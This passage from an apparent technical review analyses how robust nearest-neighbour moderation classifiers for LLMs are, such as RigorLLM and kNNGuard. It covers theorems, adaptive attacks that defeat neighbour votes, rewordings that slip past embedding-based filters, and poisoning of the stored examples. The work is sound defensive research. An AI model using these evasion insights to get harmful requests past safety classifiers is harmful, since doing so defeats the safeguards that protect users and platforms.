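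Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove the negative half with an example. They spread messages evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and each message's chance of being harmful equals its position. If k, the number of neighbours that vote, grows no faster than log n, where n is the number of messages, then for large collections there is at least an even chance that the vote wrongly labels as harmful some point in a short stretch just left of the middle. Many other messages should be robust throughout regions that contain this stretch, so one such error means the vote is not robust for any of them.

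The number of dimensions, d, still matters for any actual collection, even though this condition looks much easier to meet (the natural logarithm of one million is only 13.8). The condition describes growth for a fixed d, and the proof in Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's appendix relies on d log n becoming small compared with k. For RigorLLM's encoder, d log n is about 32,000 with 2,500 examples and 57,000 with one million, so a vote that followed this proof would need many more neighbours than that.

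Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also study kernel classifiers, in which every stored example votes with a weight that depends on its distance. Their guarantee requires the weight to fall faster than any power of the distance. They tested two kernels on points from two circles, with 20% of the labels wrong. With exponentially falling weights, astuteness approached the maximum of 0.8. With weights of 1/(1 + x²), where x is the scaled distance, accuracy remained good but astuteness was poor, and it was worse for larger robust regions.

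Inverse-distance weights, which kNNGuard uses, have a further problem even when only the k nearest examples vote. The weight 1/d grows without limit as an embedding approaches a stored example, so that example eventually outvotes all the others, however large k is. In an area with mixed labels, an attacker needs to move a harmful message only as far as the nearest harmless example, and that distance shrinks to zero as the collection grows.

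### Whether a lower dimension helps

These calculations use all 4,096 dimensions, but real embeddings may vary in far fewer directions. The number of these directions is called the intrinsic dimension. If all the stored embeddings lay in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m could replace d in both proofs, because any ball in the full space intersects the subspace in an m-dimensional ball. This holds even if the attacker moves the message out of the subspace. If the embeddings lie on a curved surface, the substitution is not automatically valid, so the lower rows of this table are optimistic.

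| Dimension | √(d n ln n), n = 2,500 | √(d n ln n), n = 1 million | d ln n, n = 2,500 | d ln n, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8,950 | 238,000 | 32,000 | 56,600 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 37,200 | 780 | 1,380 |
| 20 | 630 | 16,600 | 160 | 280 |
| 1 | 140 | 3,700 | 8 | 14 |

The first two columns give k from the 2018 theorem, with its constants set to one. The next two give the quantity that k must greatly exceed in the 2021 proof.

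A lower dimension helps a large platform substantially. With one million examples and an intrinsic dimension of 20, a k of a few thousand would be well above 280 and still less than 1% of the collection. It helps less with 2,500 examples, because a k of 800, five times 160, would include about a third of the collection, and neighbours that far down the list may have little in common with the message.

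Wang and colleagues note that Theorem 3.1 also holds when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the space, so a lower dimension does not help small values of k such as five, which are still too low in a mixed area.

### Regions that extend away from the data

A low intrinsic dimension can also help without any averaging over neighbours. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study the vote with k = 1, where each stored example controls its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other stored example. If the examples densely cover a thin surface in a space with many more dimensions, the cells are narrow along the surface but extend far from it. A push straight off the surface leaves the embedding in the same cell, so the label does not change.

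Attacks on neural networks often push points in directions nearly perpendicular to the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two circles placed in spaces of various dimensions, then attacked the networks. Depending on the dimension, 88% to 97% of the changes to the points were within 10° of perpendicular to the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all the altered points correctly.

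Their Theorem 3 gives a condition for robustness. Suppose that harmful and harmless messages lie on separate surfaces at least D apart, that all labels are certain, and that every point on either surface has a stored example of its own kind within a distance δ. An attacker who moves a harmful message's embedding by up to ε then cannot change its label if

δ ≤ D − 2ε.

This applies the earlier margin condition, ε < (D − δ)/2, to all messages at once and ignores ties. For the vote to withstand shifts of 0.15 when D = 0.80, every harmful message must be within 0.50 of a stored harmful example.

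The number of examples this takes depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the 4,096 dimensions of the embedding space. Suppose harmful messages fill an m-dimensional cube whose opposite corners are 2 apart, the largest possible distance between embeddings of length one. Halving the cube along each of its m directions and storing one example at the centre of each piece puts every point in the cube within 0.50 of an example. This takes 2ᵐ examples, which is 1,024 for 10 dimensions, about one million for 20 and about one trillion for 40. A better arrangement would need fewer examples, but the number would still grow exponentially with m.

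*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), a follow-up, presents this result as the complement of Wang and colleagues' finding for small k, because it covers labels that are certain rather than uncertain. Theorem A.2 already covered labels that are certain, but it required only "enough examples", whereas the geometric argument gives a distance that a platform could try to measure. The platform could take harmful messages that are not in its collection, measure the distance from each to the nearest stored harmful example, and compare the largest distances with D − 2ε. Such a sample could reveal gaps in the collection but could not prove that there are none.

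The assumption that the classes lie on separate surfaces is harder to defend for moderation. If a question about recognising a poison and one about using it have nearly the same embedding, D is close to zero and the condition cannot hold for any useful ε. The geometry should help most against disguises that push the embedding off the surface, as appended gibberish may do by making a message look unlike ordinary text. A rewording that makes a threat resemble a harmless question is more likely to move the embedding along the surface, where the cells are narrow.

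### What the citation supports

Yuan and colleagues cite the 2018 paper once to say that neighbour votes resist adversarial noise and once to say that they are "more robust". The paper supports the first claim only under conditions that RigorLLM has not been shown to meet. Yuan and colleagues searched for the k that performed best but do not report its value, so readers cannot tell how close it is to the k in Theorem 3.3.

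RigorLLM is very unlikely to come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Its artificial embeddings could in principle raise the total above 9,000, but they all belong to the harmful categories, and the collection contains at most about 2,200 harmless examples. A vote among 9,000 neighbours would therefore have a harmful majority for every message, including a request for a recipe. Artificial embeddings also violate the theorem's assumption that the stored examples are independent random draws from the messages the classifier will face.

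With a small k, the argument for robustness depends on labels being certain and coverage being dense. Yuan and colleagues added the artificial embeddings to improve coverage, but the theorems cannot establish whether these fill the right gaps, so that has to be tested empirically.

Calling neighbour votes "more robust" implies a comparison with other classifiers, and the 2018 theorems compare them only with the Bayes optimal classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the claim better support by proving that a nearest-neighbour classifier can need exponentially fewer examples than an idealised form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered copies of its training data. But their proof assumes that the data lie on two flat, parallel surfaces and that the labels are certain.

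Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) also cite this theory in general terms, listing both papers in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* as evidence that neighbour votes are robust. They describe Theorem 3.3 as giving a lower bound on the k required, but the theorem gives a sufficient k, and the 2021 result shows that a slower-growing k can be enough.

The experiments in these papers are closer to RigorLLM's situation than the large-k theorem is. Wang and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers on three small datasets. Attacks that used the stored examples did more damage than attacks prepared on a substitute model. A neural network was a less effective substitute than a classifier that worked more like a neighbour vote. On images of digits, the attack prepared on a neural network spread its changes over many pixels. This moved an image away from the stored examples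 of both digits, so its nearest neighbour often stayed the same.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern on handwritten digits. They altered images to fool a network trained to resist attacks, changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of these images correctly. They then designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The attack repeatedly moved an image away from neighbours with the correct label and towards neighbours with other labels. This fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. Some of the altered digits had also begun to look like the wrong digit to people, so not every changed label was clearly a mistake. RigorLLM's tests used attacks designed for other models, the kind that neighbour votes resisted in both papers.

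## How the encoder weakens the guarantee

These theorems concern movements of the embedding, but a user changes the text or image, and the encoder determines how far the embedding then moves. A robustness radius of 0.15 in the embedding space might cover a thorough rewording with one encoder but not even a single typo with another.

### From embedding distance to input distance

The Lipschitz constant L of an encoder F is the smallest number for which

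‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In other words, L is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a distance. If an attacker changes an image by δ, the embedding moves by at most L‖δ‖. The margin condition guarantees the verdict while that movement stays below (b − a)/2, so the verdict survives if

‖δ‖ < (b − a) / (2L).

With the earlier margin of 0.15 and L = 10, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.015 in the input. For a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, that means changing one pixel by at most three levels, or at most 14 pixels by one level each. Nobody would notice such changes, and a guarantee against them is worth little.

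L is only an upper bound on how much the encoder stretches the distance between two inputs. A large L means that the encoder stretches some pair by that much, but other changes to an input may move the embedding less. For a given image, only the stretching near it matters, and this local constant may be much smaller than L.

Rescaling the embeddings doesn't change the protected radius, because dividing every embedding by ten also divides L, a and b by ten. If all embeddings have length one, no two can be more than 2 apart, so the protected radius cannot exceed 1/L.

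A low L could conflict with accuracy, because an encoder that barely reacts to changes may also fail to separate inputs that need different labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this conflict isn't inherent for images. It proves that a function with a small local Lipschitz constant can be both accurate and robust when different classes are well separated, as they are in the standard image datasets. Existing methods for training robust networks still lose accuracy, however. Moderation also has harder cases than these datasets. For example, changing one word in a meme's caption can turn a joke into a threat while most pixels stay the same, and an encoder that separates the two versions has to turn that small difference in input into a larger difference in output.

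### Counting changes to text

Euclidean distance suits images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. An attacker can't change text this gradually, since there is no intermediate step between "kill" and "kiss". An encoder turns each token into a vector before processing it, and one could calculate a Lipschitz constant for changes to those vectors. But a user can only replace one token with another, so even the smallest possible edit may change the vector a lot.

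One alternative is to count edits. Let c be the largest shift that a single edit can cause in any text. By the triangle inequality, m edits shift the embedding by at most m·c, and the verdict survives if

m·c < (b − a) / 2.

Here c replaces L. With a margin of 0.15, a guarantee against three replaced words requires c below 0.05, so the cosine similarity must stay above 0.9987 after every replacement. The typos in *Prototype Transformer* moved short sentences by more than four times the margin on average, so the condition fails for such sentences at the first edit.

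The number of edits is also a poor guide to meaning, since one added "not" can matter more than a full paraphrase. A platform could instead list the changes it considers harmless, such as replacements from a table of synonyms, and find the largest shift that any combination causes. A 20-word message with five options for each word has about 95 trillion combinations. Even if testing a sample of them finds no dangerous rewording, one may still exist among the rest.

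### How much encoders stretch changes to images

For images, researchers can measure the stretching directly, as Sitawarin and Wagner did in their 2019 defence paper. They built nearest-neighbour votes with k = 75 on several encoders for handwritten digits. For each encoder, they calculated the largest factor by which it stretches a very small change to an image, and averaged that factor over a thousand images. They also attacked each vote and recorded the average Euclidean change needed to alter the label, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

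| What the vote compares | Stretching factor | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1 | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Ordinary network | 26.2 | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Network trained to cluster each class | 37.8 | 99.4% | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder | 1.5 | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.1 | 96.8% | 2.09 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.8 | 97.3% | 3.04 |

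An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it, and a variational autoencoder does the same with some randomness added.

The vote on raw pixels withstood the largest changes but made the most mistakes on ordinary images. The network trained to cluster each class was the most accurate, but it amplified changes to the input the most and was the easiest to fool. This is a concern for moderation because contrastive training has much the same aim. But the networks were small and the images simple, so the result may not carry over to large text encoders.

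The stretching factor doesn't determine robustness by itself. The variational autoencoder stretched changes far less than the ordinary network, yet nearest-neighbour votes using the two encoders were about equally easy to fool. The autoencoder's embeddings may also lie closer together, which would shrink the margins. A platform choosing between encoders would therefore need to compare the margin divided by the stretching factor.

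A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 93.0% of them correctly, and an average change of 0.21 was enough to fool it. When a neighbour vote replaced the network's final layer, the average change needed fell to 0.14. After adversarial training, it took an average change of 1.24 to fool the network and 2.30 to fool the neighbour vote. Both classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly. So the vote added robustness only when the encoder was already fairly stable. The figure of 2.30 may be too high, because Sitawarin and Wagner later found that this attack often missed smaller changes that would have worked.

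They also built a system with a provable guarantee. They trained an autoencoder whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and used a single nearest neighbour, so the guaranteed radius in pixels is half of how much farther an image's embedding is from the nearest wrong example than from the nearest right one. With embeddings from the first layer, the guaranteed radius averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.5 for 80% of test images. Attacks on this system needed an average change of 1.82 to succeed, so the true average radius lies between 0.86 and 1.82.

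The guarantee weakened in deeper layers. In the deepest layer tested, only 27% of images had a guaranteed radius of 0.5, compared with 81% for raw pixels. An encoder with L = 1 can't lengthen any distance but can shorten many, and this one shortened the distances between classes. Accuracy rose only from 96.8% to 97.5%.

### Encoders that magnify small changes without limit

If L is very large, the formula gives almost no protection. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier can still be robust in that case if it can decline to answer and the attacker can't choose which way the embedding moves.

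In this model, the attacker makes a change too small to affect the true label, but that change can move the embedding any distance along a random line through its starting point or, more generally, within a random subspace. The attacker knows the encoder, the input, its label and the line, and picks the point on the line that is worst for the classifier. The model is meant to represent networks that magnify small changes. It could also describe changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which people notice but which don't affect what a picture shows.

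Theorem 4.1 shows that every classifier forced to give a label fails under this model. For at least one label, the attacker succeeds on nearly all inputs with that label in about half of all directions or more. The proof starts with a ball so large that moving its centre from the origin to any typical embedding barely changes its contents. With two or more labels, at least one covers no more than half of the ball, so a random point in the ball has a different label at least half the time. Choosing a random point amounts to choosing a random direction from the input's embedding and then a distance, so in about half of all directions or more, some distance gives a wrong label.

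With 512 dimensions and a tolerance of 10% in the probabilities, the ball's radius must be 226 times that of the region containing typical embeddings. Embeddings of length one can't move that far, but the argument also works on a sphere. At least one label covers no more than half of the sphere's surface. If a message has that label, a random point on the surface has a different label at least half the time, and a circle around the sphere connects the message's embedding to that point.

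The theorem doesn't determine which label is vulnerable, and in moderation, missing a harmful message has different consequences from blocking a harmless one. A platform could label every message harmful unless it lies close to a stored harmless example. In this model, harmful messages would then be hard to disguise, while harmless messages would be easy to alter so that they are labelled harmful, which few users want to do. But the platform would also block harmless messages about unfamiliar topics.

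### A neighbour vote that can abstain

Balcan and colleagues instead let the classifier answer "don't know". Their rule uses a single nearest neighbour and two distances, σ and τ:

1. Before use, delete every stored example that has an example with another label within distance σ.
2. For a new input, find the nearest remaining example.
3. If it is closer than τ, give its label. Otherwise, abstain.

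The attacker can now get a wrong label only by bringing the embedding within τ of an example with that label. In high dimensions, a random line through the embedding rarely passes that close. If the nearest such example is 2τ away, the probability is one third in two dimensions, 13% in three, and below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ in 512.

For m stored examples in n dimensions, the chance that the attacker succeeds on a random line is at most about

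m (Cτ / r)ⁿ⁻¹,

where r is the distance to the nearest example with a wrong label and C is a constant. The bound is useful only if τ is much smaller than r and n is large. If the attacker can move the embedding anywhere in a random subspace instead of along a line, the bound weakens as the subspace gains dimensions.

A small τ also makes the classifier abstain more often on ordinary inputs. By Theorem 5.3, abstention stays rare if nearly all ordinary inputs fall into clusters of radius τ/2 and each cluster is common enough to contain stored examples. The method therefore needs tight clusters within each class and wide gaps between classes.

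These results come from testing the rule on CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional embeddings from an encoder trained contrastively with class labels. The attacker's best move along each random line was calculated exactly.

| Classifier | Wrong on unaltered images | Wrong under attack | Abstains on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no abstaining | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| τ = 3, no examples deleted | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
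| τ = 2, no examples deleted | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, σ = 2 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Much of the difference came from deleting examples near the boundary between classes. When these examples were kept, the attacker still succeeded on at least a third of the images, despite the 512 dimensions. For those images, τ was evidently not small compared with r. With an encoder trained without class labels, the settings in the last row gave an error rate of 3.1% under attack, but the classifier abstained on half of the unaltered images. An ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which never abstains, had an accuracy of roughly zero under the same attack.

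The model's weak point is its assumption that attacks move data in random directions, because a user who can run the encoder can choose among rewordings. Balcan and colleagues extend their result to directions that aren't uniformly random, as long as none is far more likely than it would be by chance, but they accept that an attacker who controls both direction and distance always succeeds. The journal version, *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2023), also lets the attacker move data an arbitrary distance.

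### What abstaining means for a platform

In moderation, abstaining usually means sending the item to a person. CaseLaw already does this when no stored case is similar enough to a post, although its designers didn't present the step as a defence against attackers. A platform that receives a million posts a day and abstains on 3.3% of them has to review 33,000 a day by hand. Attackers can increase that number by submitting many unusual posts. The platform also has to decide whether a post stays visible while it waits for review.

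A chatbot can't keep a user waiting for a reviewer. It could refuse, ask the user to rephrase, or pass the message to a slower and more accurate classifier. Refusing treats every unfamiliar request as harmful. Asking the user to rephrase lets an attacker try again without penalty and hints that the last message was far from the stored examples.

The "wrong under attack" column counts an abstention as a success for the defender. This is reasonable if the reviewer or second classifier usually gets the right answer, but a tired reviewer may also miss a disguised threat. To choose τ, Balcan and colleagues minimise the error rate under attack plus a constant times the abstention rate. With a constant of 2, for example, an extra percentage point of abstentions is worthwhile only if it removes more than two points of error. A platform with few reviewers would choose a larger constant.

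### Deep kNN and its credibility score

An earlier method, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), used neighbours from inside a neural network to decide when to distrust its answer. The network processes an image in successive layers, each of which produces its own vector. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that an altered image starts out close to images of its true class and drifts towards the wrong class as it passes through the layers. A vote among the image's nearest neighbours in each layer should therefore reveal a disagreement that the final answer does not show.

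Deep kNN finds the k nearest training images in each layer. For each label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that carry a different label. The label's score is the share of images in a calibration set, a separate set of correctly labelled images, that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours. Deep kNN chooses the label with the highest score, and that score is the credibility of the answer.

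For example, four layers with k = 75 give 300 neighbours. If 30 of them disagree with the label "6", and 150 of 750 calibration images have 30 or more disagreeing neighbours, "6" gets a score of 0.20. Low credibility means the training images offer little support for any label, so a system could abstain when credibility is below some threshold.

Papernot and McDaniel first tested Deep kNN on images altered to fool the underlying network. Each cell gives the accuracy of the network alone, then that of Deep kNN.

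| Images | Single-step attack | Repeated-step attack | Attack seeking the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 27.1% / 54.9% | 0.7% / 16.8% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| House numbers | 9.3% / 28.6% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 4.7% / 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 12.3% / 22.3% | 6.5% / 13.6% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

Deep kNN improved every result, and the improvement was largest where the attack stopped at the smallest change that fooled the network. Most of its wrong answers also had low credibility. But none of these attacks took the neighbours into account.

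The researchers then tried an adaptive attack that targeted the first layer. It succeeded on 19.6% of the digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of the house numbers with a limit of 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, and that the attack had therefore changed what the images showed.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, repeated the digit test with a stronger adaptive attack that accounted for the votes in all the layers. They used k = 75 and assumed that the attacker knew the network, the training images and the calibration set. Deep kNN classified 98.83% of the unaltered images correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, accuracy fell to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% under the older adaptive attack. With a limit of 0.3, it fell to zero. Accuracy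 also fell to zero when the attack penalised larger Euclidean changes instead of setting a fixed limit, with an average change of 2.16.

The same experiments included a neighbour vote on raw pixels, without a network. It classified 85% of the images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner suspect that this kind of limit is poorly suited to an attack on pixel distances, so the gap between 85% and 17% may exaggerate the effect of the network. Still, the gap fits the Lipschitz argument, because a vote on pixels has no encoder to magnify the change.

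A credibility threshold of 0.1 would have rejected most of the altered images, but 28% would still have passed with a limit of 0.2, and 43% with a limit of 0.3. It would also have lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.83% to 91.15%, a large drop for a task as easy as reading digits. Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't designed their attack to raise credibility, and they expected more images to pass if it were adjusted to do so.

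### Searching billions of images

Another way to seek robustness is to cover the space more densely. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, using databases of up to 50 billion images. They assumed that an attack pushes an image away from anything a camera could have produced, and that replacing it with its closest real images would undo the damage. Their system finds the 50 nearest images, looks up what a classifier predicted for each, and averages these predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. The submitted image determines only which neighbours the system retrieves.

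They tested the system on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, using alterations with a vector length 6% of the image's. The attacker used either the defender's classifier or a smaller, similar one, and did not account for the search in either case.

| Database | Unaltered images | Attack using the same classifier | Attack using a smaller classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
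| 1.3 million ImageNet images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images chosen by hashtag | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion random images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

A billion images with hashtags related to the task worked better than 50 billion random ones, although the larger database also used more compressed embeddings. In a separate comparison of equal-sized databases, choosing images by hashtag added one to four percentage points. Each doubling of the database added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size requires adding more images than the last.

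Embeddings from early layers of the network lost less accuracy than those from later layers as the attack grew stronger, but they were less accurate to begin with. Dubey and colleagues explain that a small change to the image has had less chance to grow in the early layers, but that those layers also respond to differences unrelated to what the image shows.

The defence failed when the attacker knew both the network and the database and targeted the search. It remained effective when the attacker's images overlapped little with the defender's, even though the attacker knew the network. Against an attacker who knew the network, the defence therefore depended on keeping the database private.

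Dubey and colleagues also point out that accuracy may overstate the danger to moderation. Many of the errors were between similar classes, such as a golden retriever and a labrador, and an attacker who wants a banned image to pass as harmless needs a bigger change in how it is classified. This is reassuring where banned and permitted images look very different, but less so where banned and permitted messages differ only in intent.

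### The 2020 retest

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved their attack and applied it to several of these systems on handwritten digits. The table gives the average Euclidean change needed to fool each system, over 100 images it originally classified correctly. The single-layer system comes from their own defence paper.

| System | Accuracy on unaltered images | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
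|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer vote | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single-layer vote, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

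A standard attack had to change an image by 1.40 on average to fool the underlying network without any neighbours. Adversarial training raised this to 2.83, higher than for any of the neighbour systems. It therefore helped far more than adding a vote to an ordinary encoder, which gave a small improvement in two cases out of three. Adding a vote to the adversarially trained network made it no more robust in this test, although it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 96.5% to as much as 98.7%.

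These figures are upper limits, because an attack can miss a smaller change that would also have worked. Sitawarin and Wagner checked this for a vote with k = 1 on raw pixels, where an exact method exists. On a task with two digits, the smallest change that worked averaged 2.48, compared with 2.75 for the 2020 attack and 3.43 for the 2019 attack. A weak attack can therefore make a system look about 40% more robust than it is.

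The retest of the web-scale method used digits and a small database, so it doesn't show how the method would do with a billion photographs. In the retest of Deep kNN, the credibility score held up better than it had in the 2019 paper. Reaching a credibility of at least 0.275 took an average change of 3.39, nearly twice the 1.75 needed just to change the label, and changes of that size were plainly visible. This is consistent with the 2019 test with a limit of 0.2, where the altered images had changed by a similar amount, 3.48 on average, and some of them passed the threshold. The score makes an attacker alter an image more heavily, which protects a platform only if heavy alterations also spoil the image for its audience.

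### Training the encoder for the vote

Ordinary adversarial training protects a network's final answer, not the neighbours in its inner layers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, added a second goal that protects the neighbours directly. For an altered image, their loss compares its similarity to reference images of the correct class with its similarity to reference images of all classes:

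loss = −log [ S(correct class) / Σ S(each class) ].

This loss is close to the contrastive loss used for ordinary encoders, but the image is the worst alteration the training procedure can find. Lowering this loss trains the encoder to keep an altered image among examples of its own class.

The team tested votes with k = 5 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The attack, which the team had designed for neighbour votes, could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

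| Layers used for the vote | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ASK | Imagenette, adversarial training | Imagenette, ASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 35.1% | 42.7% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Fourth block | 36.7% | 43.6% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Both | 41.0% | 45.9% | 34.5% | 35.8% |

ASK improved accuracy under attack in every case, by 1.3 to 7.6 percentage points. It also raised the accuracy of the network's own answers under a standard attack, from 31.7% to 40.4% on CIFAR-10. But even the best vote misclassified more than half of the altered images, and the test allowed only changes that are hard to see.

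Hiding the details of the vote gave limited protection. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, a vote on the fourth block had an accuracy of 55.2% when the attack targeted the wrong layer, compared with 36.7% when it targeted the right one. But an attack on both layers reduced accuracy to 37.1%, so an attacker who doesn't know the layer can target several.

Wang and colleagues also examined which images resisted their attack. Of the images that kept their label, 87% originally had 50 nearest neighbours that all had the same label, compared with only 23% of the images that changed label. A platform could check its own collection without running an attack, by counting how many harmful messages have unanimous neighbours. A low share would be a warning, but a high share would not prove the system robust, because agreement among neighbours doesn't measure how far a rewording will move the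 embedding.

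## Choosing, generating and protecting the stored examples

In the ASK experiments, images whose neighbours all had the same label were the hardest to attack. A platform can make neighbours' labels match more often without retraining its encoder, by deleting stored examples whose labels differ from those around them or by adding examples where the collection has few. Either step changes what the classifier can catch, because it labels messages using only the stored examples. For the same reason, anyone who can add false entries to the collection can influence how messages are classified.

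### Removing contradictory examples

A vote with k = 1 is easy to upset, because a single mislabelled example decides the verdict for every message nearest to it. Wang and colleagues, who had found that robustness for mixed labels seemed to require an impractically large k, proposed keeping k = 1 and cleaning the collection beforehand. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each stored example, look at the labels of its k′ nearest stored examples. If the share with one label exceeds 1/2 + Δ, that label becomes the example's "confident label". Otherwise it has none.
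2. Mark the example for keeping if its own label matches its confident label and every stored example within a distance r has the same confident label.
3. Find the largest subset of the collection that includes all the marked examples and in which opposite labels lie more than r apart. Delete everything else.
4. Label each new message by its nearest remaining example.

The number of neighbours in the first step is

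k′ = 3 ln(2n/δ) / Δ²,

where n is the number of stored examples and δ the acceptable chance of failure. In their tests, the researchers set Δ to 0.45 and δ to 0.1. For a collection of RigorLLM's size, about 2,500 examples, k′ would then be 160, and at least 153 of the 160 would have to agree. With Δ = 0.1, k′ would be about 3,200, more than the whole collection. A small platform therefore has to use a strict standard, which a rare kind of threat with 30 stored examples cannot meet unless other harmful examples surround it.

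Marked examples never conflict with one another. If a marked harmful example had a harmless one within r, the harmless one would have "harmful" as its confident label, so the algorithm would not mark it. Wang and colleagues considered skipping the marking and keeping the largest subset with the required gap, but rejected this because the choice of subset can be unstable even in a large collection.

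Theorem 4.2 gives the cleaned collection a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ, with high probability, at every message that meets two conditions. The labels around the message must lean clearly towards one side, by more than Δ, out to a distance of slightly more than r + τ. And the area within τ of the message must contain at least a share

(2C₀/n) · (d ln n + ln(1/δ))

of all messages, where d is the number of dimensions and C₀ a constant. This makes it very likely that a marked example lies within τ. Unlike the earlier theorem for small k, this one does not need certain labels. With Δ = 0.1, it is enough that slightly more than 60% of labels agree.

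However, the proof does not support the stated radius of r − 2τ. Suppose r = 0.30 and τ = 0.02, so a harmful message has a marked harmful example within 0.02, and every remaining harmless example is more than 0.30 from that marked example. If an attacker moves the message by a distance s, the harmful example is at most 0.02 + s away and every harmless one is more than 0.28 − s away. The verdict is safe up to s = 0.13, which is r/2 − τ. The formula r − 2τ gives 0.26, but after that move the harmful example could be 0.28 away and a harmless one only 0.02. A platform that wants a given radius therefore needs a gap of more than twice that radius.

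The density condition is also demanding. With C₀ set to one and the δ term left out, the required share for RigorLLM's 2,500 examples in 4,096 dimensions is about 2,600% of all messages, so no message could meet the condition. With a million examples, the share is 11%, falling to 0.055% if their embeddings lie in a flat subspace of 20 dimensions.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets:

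- Halfmoon, an artificial set of points forming two crescents, with 2,000 stored examples in two dimensions
- Abalone, where the task is to tell from seven measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, with 500 stored examples
- images of the digits 1 and 7, with 2,000 stored examples of 784 pixels each

They compared the cleaned collection with an ordinary single-neighbour classifier and with versions that also stored attacked copies of the examples under their original labels. On Halfmoon and Abalone, the cleaned collection gave the highest accuracy under attack, whether or not the attacker knew the system. In the white-box tests on the digits, it did slightly worse than the others against small changes and better against large ones. The researchers explain this by the amount of data relative to the dimension. Halfmoon has 1,000 examples per dimension, Abalone about 71 and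 the digits fewer than three. RigorLLM has about 0.6, although that figure would be less discouraging if its data had a low intrinsic dimension.

### Adversarial pruning

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, dropped the confident labels and used the simpler rule that Wang and colleagues had rejected. Their method, adversarial pruning, keeps the largest subset of examples in which any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. They link every pair of examples that breaks this rule, then look for the smallest set of examples whose deletion removes all the links. A standard matching algorithm solves this exactly when there are two labels. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

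If one harmless example sits among ten harmful ones, adversarial pruning deletes only the harmless one. The deletion rule that Balcan and colleagues combined with abstaining would delete all eleven. Deleting only the harmless example makes sense if a moderator mislabelled it. But the example may be a question about recognising a poison, stored among ten requests for help using one. Pruning then removes the platform's only evidence that some messages on the topic are harmless, and the classifier will flag the next question like it.

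Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. For a single-neighbour vote, they could calculate the smallest successful attack exactly. The table shows six of the datasets, with a pruning distance of 0.3. The last two columns give the average change needed to alter an input's label, measured by the feature that changed most.

| Data | Examples kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change needed before | Change needed after |
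|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer records | 473 of 483 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| Two types of clothing | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Halfmoon | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 |
| Diabetes records | 379 of 568 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |
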